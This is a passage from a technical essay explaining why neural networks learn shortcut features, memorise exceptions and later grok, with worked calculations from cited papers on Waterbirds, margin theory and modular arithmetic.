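At the learning rate of 0.05 used in the simulations, 84 units of time are about 1,700 steps and 571 are about 11,400. Within this range, the recovery time is roughly inversely proportional to the loss gap, since their product is between 4.5 and 6 in every row. In this idealized case, any gap is large enough if training runs long enough, and smaller gaps need longer training. The formula ignores the other neurons and the random inputs, so I would trust the proportions more than the exact times.

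Earlier experiments gave similar results. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied how simple the shortcut was and how well it predicted the label, and found that simpler and more predictive shortcuts slowed the learning of the intended feature. They too found that separate subnetworks formed for the two features and that the shortcut remained after the network had fully learned the intended feature. The network did not always learn the two features in separate phases, so it is a simplification to say that it learns the shortcut first and then the intended solution.

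### Shortcuts as the fastest directions of a kernel

A different line of theory explains the speed of shortcuts through the *neural tangent kernel*, a function that measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of outputs across the data that training corrects independently of each other. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\kappa$ falls as $e^{-\eta\kappa t}$, so a pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn.

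Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out these eigenvalues for a linear network and clustered data. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. In a dataset with a shortcut, most examples belong to clusters that share it, such as landbirds on land, so the network learns the shortcut first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly finds that networks first learn the features that explain more of the variance, but that small-batch noise can later favor the intended features.

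With squared error and a constant kernel, there is no gradient starvation. Each pattern follows its own schedule regardless of how well the network has learned the others. Slow learning alone would then be only a delay, but Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts can keep a larger influence after training has converged. When the centers of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of a cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data is

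$$\frac{\pi m}{V + \pi m^2},$$

up to its sign, where $m$ is the distance of the cluster's center from the origin and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Take $m = 1$ and compare a cluster that holds 95% of the data with one that holds 5%. If $V = 1$, the large cluster's direction gets ten times the weight of the small one's, but if $V = 0.01$ it gets only 1.2 times the weight. The network leans on the common feature because the data are noisy and the rare feature explains few of them. This is the best a linear network can do on the training loss, so training it for longer would not help.

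Adding Pezeshki and colleagues' output penalty does not remove this preference either. In the linear theory, the penalty makes no difference under squared error, and under cross-entropy a very strong penalty only pushes the network toward the squared-error solution. Gradient descent's tendency toward maximum-margin solutions therefore can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

Lim and colleagues also tested the idea on a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, using the Waterbirds pictures and a dataset of faces. The shortcut labels matched the kernel's top eigenfunctions more closely than the true labels did. However, they chose the shortcut labels based on the trained network's predictions, so the test shows that the network learned labels that fit its kernel, but is weaker evidence that the kernel could have identified the shortcut in advance. A test with handwritten digits partly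 avoids this problem, because they added the shortcut themselves, as a small patch in the corner of the images. Enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels aligned the shortcut more closely with the kernel.

### How much predictivity offsets how much availability

A network can rely more on a feature it learns faster even when that feature predicts the label less well. Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested this with lists of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a single layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one that required XOR. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. When the easy feature matched it in only 80%, the network still relied more on the easy one. The lowest possible loss is 0.500 nats using only the easy feature and 0.325 using only the hard one. The network therefore favored the easy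 feature despite a gap of 0.175 nats, three times that of the cow pictures with 1% counterexamples. When the easy feature was much less predictive than that, the network did rely on the hard one.

Networks generally relied on the feature that a linear readout could already extract before training. When color and shape both determined an image's label, networks learned color, which was easier to read out before training, and became worse at representing shape than they had been at the start. Training can therefore weaken the representation of an unused feature.

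Hermann and colleagues later varied predictivity and availability separately. They generated a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$, which the intended solution uses. Each follows a bell curve whose center is positive for one class and negative for the other. The distance between the centers determines the feature's predictivity, which is how often its sign matches the label. They fixed predictivity at 90% for the core feature and varied it between 50% and 90% for the shortcut. They then multiplied each feature by an amplification factor and embedded both in a list of 100 numbers. Amplifying the shortcut up to 64 times as much as the core feature made it more available without changing how well it predicted the label.

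To measure how much a network used each feature, they tested it on a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of the two. The *reliance* score is 1 if the predictions follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. Even the statistically best classifier uses the shortcut somewhat, because two imperfect features can predict better than one. So they subtracted its reliance score from the network's and called the difference the *shortcut bias*. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units and trained for 100 passes over 3,200 examples, and they averaged each result over ten runs.

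When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In one example the bias was 0.53, more than a quarter of the distance between relying only on the core feature and relying only on the shortcut.

With a 64-fold amplification and a shortcut that was 85% predictive, deeper networks had a larger bias toward the shortcut. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce this bias, while networks without nonlinear units had little. Hiding the core feature behind several layers of random nonlinear transformations also pushed networks toward the shortcut, even with equal amplification.

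They repeated the test with pictures and a ResNet-18. Each picture contained a circle and a square, whose colors encoded the shortcut and the core feature. When both features were equally predictive, making the circle larger increased the network's bias toward it. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased toward it even when its color was less predictive. In Waterbirds pictures, enlarging the bird, covering parts of the background or removing the background's color made networks rely more on the bird. Backgrounds may be common shortcuts partly because they take up much of the picture.

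#### Reading off an exchange rate

The paper's theory for wide two-layer networks gives a simple rule for the balance. Let $\alpha$ be the amplification of a feature and $\mu$ the distance of its class centers from zero, in standard deviations. A network with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$. The features balance when

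$$\alpha_s\,\mu_s = \alpha_c\,\mu_c, \qquad \mu = \Phi^{-1}(\text{predictivity}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a core feature that is 90% predictive, $\mu_c$ is 1.28, which gives the values below. The loss gap compares predictors that use only the sign of one feature.

| Shortcut predictivity | Loss gap (nats) | Extra amplification that balances it |
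|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.098 | 1.24 times |
| 80% | 0.175 | 1.52 times |
| 70% | 0.286 | 2.4 times |
| 60% | 0.348 | 5.1 times |
| 51% | 0.368 | 51 times |

By this rule, a shortcut 64 times as strong as the core feature would win even if it were barely more predictive than chance. If a shortcut is 90% predictive and has twice the core feature's amplification, the core feature needs to be 99.5% predictive to match it. At four times the amplification, the core feature could be wrong only about once in seven million examples to match it.

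These numbers are a rough guide at best, because the derivation approximates the kernel and assumes that each class forms a very tight cluster. Lim and colleagues criticize that assumption as unrealistic, and the paper's own experiments don't satisfy it. The difference in sensitivity is also subtle and appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity that the theory tracks. The theory and the experiments do agree that a modest advantage in availability can outweigh a large loss gap. However, the experiments used a fixed length of training, so they don't show whether the networks would rely more on the core feature if trained for longer.

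### When longer training helps

Longer training can recover the intended solution if the errors still provide a signal for it and the network can learn from that signal starting from its current weights. Both conditions hold in the idealized XOR case with a fixed share of counterexamples, where the delay is long but finite. The first condition fails in the crescent example because the straight line classifies every training point correctly, leaving almost no error to provide a signal.

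Even a strong signal may not be enough for a network to learn the intended solution. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, some small one-layer models remained stuck on the shortcut when it worked for 70% or more of the examples. The counterexamples, where the shortcut failed, kept producing large gradients. But these pointed almost exactly opposite to the gradients from the other examples throughout training, so any step that helped with the counterexamples made the rest worse. Two-layer models had the same conflict early in training, but many of them still learned the intended solution.

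The signal for the other solution can disappear permanently, most clearly in a regression task, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) generated each target as a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. A wide enough network can fit every target exactly, noise included, for a training loss of zero. It can also learn the best-fitting linear function, whose training loss is about as large as the noise. They proved that with enough training examples, gradient descent with very small steps ends up almost exactly at that linear function, however wide the network is, and stays there no matter how long training continues.

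Early in training, when the weights are still very small, neurons change direction much faster than they grow. With many examples, they can turn toward only two directions, that of the true linear function and its opposite. By the time the neurons start to grow, they have all lined up with one of these directions, so a network of thousands of neurons behaves like a network of two and cannot fit thousands of noisy targets. Solutions with lower loss still exist, but no small step from the network's current weights leads toward them.

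Boursier and Flammarion call the number of examples at which this begins the *optimization threshold*. In the proof, it grows with the number of inputs $d$ roughly as $d^3 \log d$. In experiments with 10,000 neurons, the threshold was about 3,000 examples for five inputs. The first version of the paper gives about 25,000 for ten inputs, which is close to the eightfold increase that cubic growth predicts. With 500 examples and five inputs, the network fitted the noise exactly, and only 31% of its neurons pointed closely along the line of the linear solution. With 5,000 examples, 91% did, and the network no longer fitted the noise. The remaining neurons lowered the training loss only slightly.

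In this task the simpler solution is the intended one, so failing to reach the lowest loss is a benefit. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that a network must eventually learn the lower-loss solution if the loss gap is large enough, since the gap here is about as large as all the noise in the targets. This need not conflict with the finding of Marty and colleagues that more data moves networks toward more complex solutions, because their complex rule also lowered the loss on new examples, whereas fitting noise requires a separate exception for each example.

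It is unclear how often real networks get stuck in this way. The proof requires small initial weights, a linear target and an artificial distribution of inputs. Experiments with a more complex target, a smoother type of unit and the optimizer Adam gave similar results, but Boursier and Flammarion note that classifiers usually fit their training data completely. Something similar can also happen without any gap in the final loss. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed that adding three points to a linearly separable dataset can make a network converge to a straight boundary, even when a curved one would stay farther from the points.

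In their XOR proof, LaBonte and Muthukumar gave the network new examples in every batch, so it could reduce its error on counterexamples only by learning XOR. Most training reuses examples, and a network that sees the same few counterexamples repeatedly can memorize them instead, after which they too stop providing a signal.

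## Memorising the exceptions while keeping the shortcut

A network that has learned to classify pictures by their background can remove the rest of its training loss without learning what a cow looks like. It keeps the background rule and memorises each counterexample using details that only that picture has. It still classifies new pictures by their background.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on two versions of a dataset. In both, an intended feature determined the label, and a stronger shortcut matched the label in 90% of examples; the rest were counterexamples. One version also gave each example its own random numbers, which the classifier could use to memorise it. Without the random numbers, the classifier learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the intended feature and got new counterexamples right. When the random numbers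 were available, it used them to fit the counterexamples, reached zero training loss and kept following the shortcut on new data. A predictor that used only the shortcut would have had the same loss in both versions, so the original loss gap cannot explain the difference.

Networks trained on Waterbirds also show signs of memorising the exceptions. Bayat and colleagues estimated that including a picture in the training set raised the network's confidence in that picture's label more for counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, than for ordinary pictures. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) switched off up to three channels of a trained network, choosing those with the largest gradients. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on counterexamples but by only about 2 points on other pictures. Accuracy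 on new counterexamples stayed fairly stable, which suggests that these channels stored particular pictures. The memorisation was far from complete, though. This network correctly classified only 48% of its training landbirds on water and 70% of its training waterbirds on land.

### Why gradient descent ends up with small weights

If both solutions can bring the loss close to zero, something other than the loss must determine which one a model learns. For linear classifiers, it is the size of the weights.

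A linear classifier multiplies the inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results. If the labels $y$ are +1 and −1, the *margin* of an example is $y\,(w \cdot x)$. A positive margin means the classification is correct, and a larger positive margin means it is more confident. Data are *separable* if some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin. Scaling up those weights then keeps lowering the loss, but the loss never reaches zero.

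The direction of the weights still changes during this growth. Once an example's margin is large, its remaining error and its pull on the weights are both roughly $e^{-\text{margin}}$. An example with a margin of 10 therefore pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a margin of 20. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins matter, and each step increases those margins. The weights gradually approach the *maximum-margin* direction, in which the smallest margin is as large as possible for weights of a given size.

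Another way to describe this direction is to look for the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i.$$

Here $\|w\|^2$, the squared *norm*, is the sum of the squared weights. Plain gradient descent tends toward this solution even without weight decay. Similar results hold for some deep networks, but the linear case is the one where we can easily calculate how much memorizing increases the squared norm.

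### What it costs to memorize k exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a task for this comparison in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers. The first is a shortcut. It is either $+B$ or $-B$, and its sign matches the label in 90% of training examples. The second is a stable feature that always equals the label. The others are random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

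A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$ and $B = 10$ classified every training example correctly, with a final loss of about $10^{-9}$. On new data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes over the training data, worse than guessing. It got about 90% of new examples right when the shortcut worked and about 30% when the shortcut failed.

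A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its squared norm is 1. The alternative is to use the shortcut and memorize the $k$ counterexamples:

1. A weight of $1/B$ on the shortcut gives every ordinary example a margin of 1. This adds $1/B^2$ to the squared norm.
2. Each counterexample now has a margin of −1, so the noise has to contribute +2.
3. The squared length of an example's noise is about $d$, and the noise of different examples is almost at right angles. Adding $2/d$ times a counterexample's noise to the weights, with the sign of its label, therefore raises its own margin by 2 and barely affects the others. This adds $(2/d)^2 \times d = 4/d$ to the squared norm.

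For $k$ counterexamples, the shortcut with memorized exceptions is cheaper than the stable feature if

$$\frac{4k}{d} + \frac{1}{B^2} < 1.$$

Puli and colleagues prove bounds that reduce to the same expression when $d$ is much larger than $k$. The maximum-margin solution mixes the two strategies. If $q$ is the left side of the inequality, the shortcut supplies a share of $1/(1+q)$ of the output on ordinary examples, and the stable feature supplies the rest. The inequality therefore also marks the point where the shortcut's share becomes the larger one. The values for $d = 1{,}000$ and $B = 10$ are as follows.

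| Counterexamples $k$ | Squared norm $q$ | Shortcut's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 250 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 500 | 2.01 | 33% |

Strengthening the shortcut from $B = 2$ to $B = 10$ raises the limit from $k = 0.19d$ to $k = 0.25d$, and no shortcut can raise it further.

The inequality does not include the total number of examples. If $d$ is 1,000 and 1% of the examples are counterexamples, a dataset of 1,000 examples has 10 exceptions, which are easy to memorize. A dataset of 100,000 has 1,000 exceptions, and memorizing them is four times as hard as using the stable feature. The average loss gap is 0.056 nats in both cases. Conversely, 100 exceptions are equally hard to memorize whether they make up 10% of the data or 0.1%, although the loss gap is about 40 times larger in the first case.

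This fits surprisingly well with the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, in which the number of examples times the loss gap must exceed a fixed threshold. That product is about 5.6 nats per counterexample when counterexamples make up 1% of the examples and 7.9 when they make up 0.1%, so it too depends mostly on the number of counterexamples.

The estimate makes memorising look slightly easier than it is. The weights that fit the exceptions also shift the margin of every other example at random, with a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{k/d}$. At $k = d/4$ this is as large as the required margin itself, so the true limit must be lower. The theorem of Puli and colleagues accounts for this by requiring $k < n/10$ for $n$ examples, $d \ge C_1 k \log(3n)$ and $B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$. Its constants are very loose. $C_2$ is about 0.7, but $C_1$ is about 5.6 million, so even a single exception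 among 1,000 examples would need about 45 million dimensions for the guarantee to hold. Puli and colleagues stress that the theorem also covers models with fewer weights than examples, but with these constants such a model would need more than 100 million examples.

Their own demonstration does not satisfy the simple inequality either. With about 100 counterexamples, $d = 300$ and $B = 10$, the left side is 1.34, so the model should have relied on the stable feature. It may still have been far from the maximum-margin solution after 50,000 passes, since convergence is extremely slow. In another run they used $d = 800$, for which the left side is 0.51, and added a weight penalty. Test accuracy rose to about 50% at best, and stronger penalties reduced it below the accuracy with no penalty. They suggest that penalising weights makes the model favour a feature that is ten times as strong.

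### When the intended solution is expensive too

In Puli and colleagues' task, the stable feature is perfect and a network needs only a single weight to use it. Recognizing a bird is harder, and a network that relies on the bird may also have to memorize some blurred or unusual pictures. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analyzed a linear model in which the intended feature is noisy. The squared norm of the shortcut solution then grows with the number of counterexamples, while the squared norm of the intended solution grows with the total number of examples, because the noisy feature is wrong on a constant fraction of them. The share of counterexamples therefore matters again. If the bird's shape is unclear in 3% of the pictures and the background misleads in 1%, a network that relies on the background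 has fewer pictures to memorize.

Their experiments varied the size of the model and used *reweighting*, which multiplies the loss on examples from rare groups so that every group counts equally. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where gender is a shortcut for hair color, the smallest network had a 25.6% error rate on new pictures from its worst group. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had worst-group error rates above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a linear model on 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, but no model large enough to fit every training picture got below 42.4%. A small model cannot memorize the counterexamples, so it can reduce their heavily weighted loss only by using the intended feature.

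Simulations with 3,000 examples confirmed that the effect of model size depends on both the share of counterexamples and the noise. Larger models did worse on the worst group when 90% of the examples matched the shortcut, but better when only half did. Larger size was also harmful only if the shortcut was no noisier than the intended feature.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), however, found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger networks trained without reweighting did as well as smaller ones or better on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size. Pretraining may matter because larger pretrained networks already represent birds more clearly, which makes the intended solution easier to learn. So a network needs the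 capacity to memorise the exceptions to fail in this way, but whether it fails depends on how hard memorising them is compared with learning the intended solution.

#### Geometric skew

The intended solution can require large weights even if it makes no mistakes. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The weight norm needed to fit the digits grew with the number of pictures, probably because larger samples contain more unusual ones. They then added a "background" number that matched the class in most of the training pictures. A classifier that uses the background for the majority has to separate only the few counterexamples by the shape of the digit, which takes much smaller weights than separating all the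 pictures by shape. They call this difference in norms a *geometric skew*.

Let $r$ be the norm needed to fit only the counterexamples by shape, divided by the norm needed to fit everything by shape. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, they prove that its weight $w_s$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

Reversing the background changes a margin by $2w_s$, so a weight $w_s$ above 0.5 is enough to misclassify a picture with a margin of 1. As the counterexamples become rarer, $r$ shrinks toward zero and the weight approaches 1. The lower bound guarantees a weight above 0.5 when $r$ is below 1/16. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. Unlike in Puli and colleagues' task, the shortcut does not have to be stronger than the intended feature.

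### Changing the loss gap but not the exceptions

Copying some of the training examples changes the average loss but not the maximum-margin solution, because a copy adds no new condition that the weights have to meet. Nagarajan and colleagues used this to separate the effects of the two. They made two versions of every picture, one in which an added cue matched the label and one in which it contradicted the label. They then copied the matching versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The distinct pictures and the exceptions to memorise were the same with or without the copies, but the loss gap between the shortcut and the intended solution was much smaller with them.

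The copies made networks rely more on the shortcut, on both handwritten digits and color photographs. The average loss gap therefore has its own influence during a training run of ordinary length. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second cause a *statistical skew*.

The simplest case shows how long it lasts. Suppose that the data contain only a perfect feature and a shortcut that is right with probability $p$, with no noise to memorize. The shortcut's contribution to the output soon reaches its balance point, which with the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 2.3 for a 99% shortcut. The contribution of the perfect feature keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time $t$. The ratio of the two is roughly

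$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\ln t},$$

so halving the network's relative reliance on the shortcut takes the square of the time. After a million units of time the ratio is still about 0.17, and reducing it to 0.08 takes a trillion. This small remainder would not cause errors on its own in such a simple task, but it shows why a network can be far from its maximum-margin solution long after it has fitted the data.

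Reweighting instead widens the loss gap. When all groups count equally, the background does not help predict the label, so a predictor that uses only the background has a loss of 0.69 nats, no better than guessing. This gap is 12 times as large as the gap for the original cow pictures. Yet the large models of Sagawa and colleagues misclassified at least 42.4% of new pictures in the worst Waterbirds group, because they could close the gap by memorising the exceptions. For a linear model that can fit all the data, reweighting does not change the maximum-margin solution.

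Discarding data worked much better than reweighting it. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed pictures until every group was as small as the smallest, leaving 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of the celebrity faces. This produces the same loss gap as reweighting, 0.69 nats. But on the faces, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Removing ordinary examples makes the intended solution easier to learn, because there are fewer pictures to fit by looking at the bird or the hair. The inequality for Puli and colleagues' task would not predict this improvement, since removing those examples does not make the exceptions any easier to memorize.

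Which pictures remain also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares small subsets of Waterbirds with identical shares of each group. Worst-group accuracy was 52.2% with subsets of difficult pictures and 64.0% with subsets of easy ones. The number of counterexamples was the same, so the counterexamples must have differed in usefulness. A network probably learns something about waterbirds from an easy picture of one on land, whereas a difficult picture may be simpler to memorize. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, likewise found that ordinary training on a chosen tenth of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

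Researchers can also vary how easily a model memorizes a single example. In a regression experiment, Bayat and colleagues gave each example its own random inputs and added errors to the targets. When the random inputs were very weak, models learned the true function and used those inputs only to fit the errors, which did little harm to their predictions on new data. When the random inputs were ten times as strong, models learned the function only partly and fitted much of the rest by memorizing. In both cases, training continued until the loss was below $10^{-6}$.

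### Taking away the advantage of memorizing

A model that uses a shortcut and memorizes the exceptions usually has unequal margins, because the shortcut raises the margin on ordinary examples and lowers it on counterexamples. Puli and colleagues proved that in their linear task, if there are more examples than dimensions, a model with the same margin on every example must use only the stable feature. They therefore tested loss functions that rise again once a margin becomes too large. These losses raised test accuracy in the linear task from below 40% to nearly 100%. On Waterbirds, four such losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over only two seeds.

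One of the four is spectral decoupling, the output penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from gradient starvation. Their derivation assumes that different examples are nearly perpendicular. In Puli and colleagues' task, examples with the same label and shortcut are far from perpendicular, yet the penalty still works. Equalizing the margins would also explain its success, so that success is weaker evidence for gradient starvation than it first appears.

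Other remedies suggest that networks often learn to detect the bird even when they barely use it to classify the image. One method keeps a trained network's features and retrains only its last layer on data in which the groups are balanced. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% for this method on Waterbirds, slightly better than the 91.6% for training the whole network to minimize the loss of its worst group. The networks had been pretrained on many photographs, so they did not have to learn what birds look like from 56 waterbirds on land.

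With suitable pretraining, a model may not need counterexamples. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes giving vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, extra pretraining to make their representations insensitive to backgrounds. These models kept a worst-group accuracy above 90% on a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture had the matching background. The loss gap was zero and there were no exceptions to memorise, so the preference for the bird must have come from the pretraining.

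## Weight decay and grokking

A network that has memorised its training data has a training loss near zero, so switching to a solution that generalises can hardly lower the loss further. Some networks switch anyway, long after they have fitted the data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delayed change in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables such as division modulo 97, where whole numbers start again at 0 after 96. The network saw half the table, with every number written as an arbitrary symbol. It got almost all of these training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the hidden half barely rose above chance before step 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly a million steps.

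The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When a network trained on 25–30% of a table of permutations, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Removing five points would therefore make it take roughly five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise together and there is no grokking.

### Two circuits for the same sums

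Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113, for $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830. Every step used the whole training set, so one step was one *epoch*, or pass over the data. With each of five seeds, the network soon answered every training pair correctly. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% much later, after around 10,000 epochs in the main run.

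By then the network was adding angles. It had learned to place each number on a circle, at five different frequencies, and to rotate by $a$ and then by $b$. For each possible answer $c$ it computed a raw score, or *logit*, of approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over the five frequencies and $A_k$ is the strength of each. For the right answer every cosine is 1, while for wrong answers the cosines largely cancel. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. Deleting the five frequencies from the logits made the network worse than chance, whereas deleting everything else lowered its loss by 70%.

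This *generalising circuit* works for any pair of numbers. Earlier in training, the network relies on a *memorising circuit*, which stores the answers to the training pairs and is useless for the others. With large enough logits, either circuit can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so neither has a loss floor like the background detector's. After grokking, the loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ nats even on the test pairs. The difference in training loss between the two circuits is therefore tiny, and its size depends on how large the weights grow.

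### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the weight penalty makes the choice. With weight decay, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the squared weight norm and $\alpha$ is the decay coefficient. Once every training answer is right, larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy, but they need larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where the two effects balance. A circuit's *efficiency* is the size of the logits it produces per unit of weight norm. The more efficient circuit can reach the same cross-entropy at a lower penalty.

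Grokking then requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a small simulation, in which each circuit's strength was a product of two weights, like the pathways described earlier. They started one of the generalising circuit's weights at 0.005 and the corresponding memorising weight at 1, and the simulated network grokked. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. When they started both circuits equally strong, test loss fell at the same time as training loss.

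Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new pair is another answer to store. The generalising circuit already gives the right answer to a new pair, so it needs no extra weight. At some dataset size the two solutions must therefore be equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this the *critical dataset size*. To measure the efficiency of each solution separately, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the trigonometric circuit supplied over 95% of the logits. For logits of a given size, the weight norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of examples, while that of the generalising networks stayed flat. The results varied a lot between seeds, possibly because some choices of frequencies are more efficient than others.

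#### A worked example

Their simulation also makes the trade easy to calculate. Let the memorising circuit contribute a logit of $m$ and the generalising circuit a logit of $g$. On a training pair both support the right answer, which gets $g+m$. On a test pair the right answer gets only $g$, and some wrong answer gets $m$. The squared norm is

$$N^2 = P_G^2\, g^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\, m^{2/\kappa},$$

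where $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the norms each circuit needs for a logit of 1, and $\kappa$ describes how quickly the output grows when all the weights are scaled up. The simulation used the invented values $P_G = 1$, $P_M = 2$ and $\kappa = 1.2$. The table divides a total logit of 10 between the circuits, with 113 possible answers. The training loss is 0.0051 nats in every row.

| Memorising logit $m$ | Generalising logit $g$ | Squared norm | Test loss (nats) |
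|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 186 | 10.0 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 120 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 73 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 47 | 0.07 |
| 1.1 | 8.9 | 43 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 10 | 46 | 0.005 |

The squared norm falls by more than three quarters while the training loss does not change at all. The test answer flips from wrong to right in the middle of the table, where $g$ overtakes $m$, so a smooth exchange produces a sudden jump in test accuracy. The cheapest split is not quite all or nothing. It has the ratio

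$$\frac{g}{m} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)},$$

which is $2^3 = 8$ here. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the cheapest option is to use only the more efficient circuit.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the memorising circuit's squared norm per unit of logit is $P_M^2 = D/1000$ for $D$ training examples, so that it grows in proportion to $D$, as in Puli and colleagues' linear task. With 4,000 examples the ratio is 8 to 1 in favour of generalising, as in the table. With 1,000, the critical size, it is 1 to 1, and with 250 it is 1 to 8. The decay coefficient $\alpha$ affects only the size of the total logit, not the ratio.

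### Watching the exchange

Training loss cannot reveal this exchange in a real network, so Nanda and colleagues defined two other measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, which indicates how well the generalising circuit works alone. *Excluded loss* is the training loss without those frequencies, which indicates how well the rest of the network still fits the data. Together they divide the main run into three phases:

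1. Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together. The network is memorising and makes no use of the five frequencies.
2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. The sum of the squared weights shrinks.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the squared weights drop sharply and test loss suddenly falls.

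In the second phase, which is the exchange in the table, the network's fit depends more and more on the generalising circuit, but its accuracy does not visibly change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the late jump in test accuracy to noise from the memorising circuit, whose wrong answers on test pairs outweigh the right ones until the circuit has faded enough. In all five seeds, memorisation finished by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

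The networks grokked sooner with stronger weight decay, after about 3,000 epochs with a decay of 3, 5,000 to 10,000 with a decay of 1, and about 20,000 with a decay of 0.3. (The appendix gives the first and last figures the other way round, which contradicts its statement that less decay makes grokking slower.) Without any regularisation, the networks did not grok and excluded loss never rose, so the generalising circuit apparently did not form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights could not. So it matters how the penalty measures weight size, and a circuit that incurs a small penalty under one measure may incur a large one under another.

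### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical dataset size to predict two effects that nobody had reported. One is *ungrokking*. If a network has learned the generalising circuit and then continues training on a small enough subset of the same data, weight decay favours memorising and test accuracy should collapse. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy remained high on the larger subsets, dropped steeply as the subsets got smaller, and was almost zero on the smallest. Some networks that continued on 800 to 1,000 pairs ended up at about 70% test accuracy. Test accuracy at each subset size was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Most of their other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave the same result.

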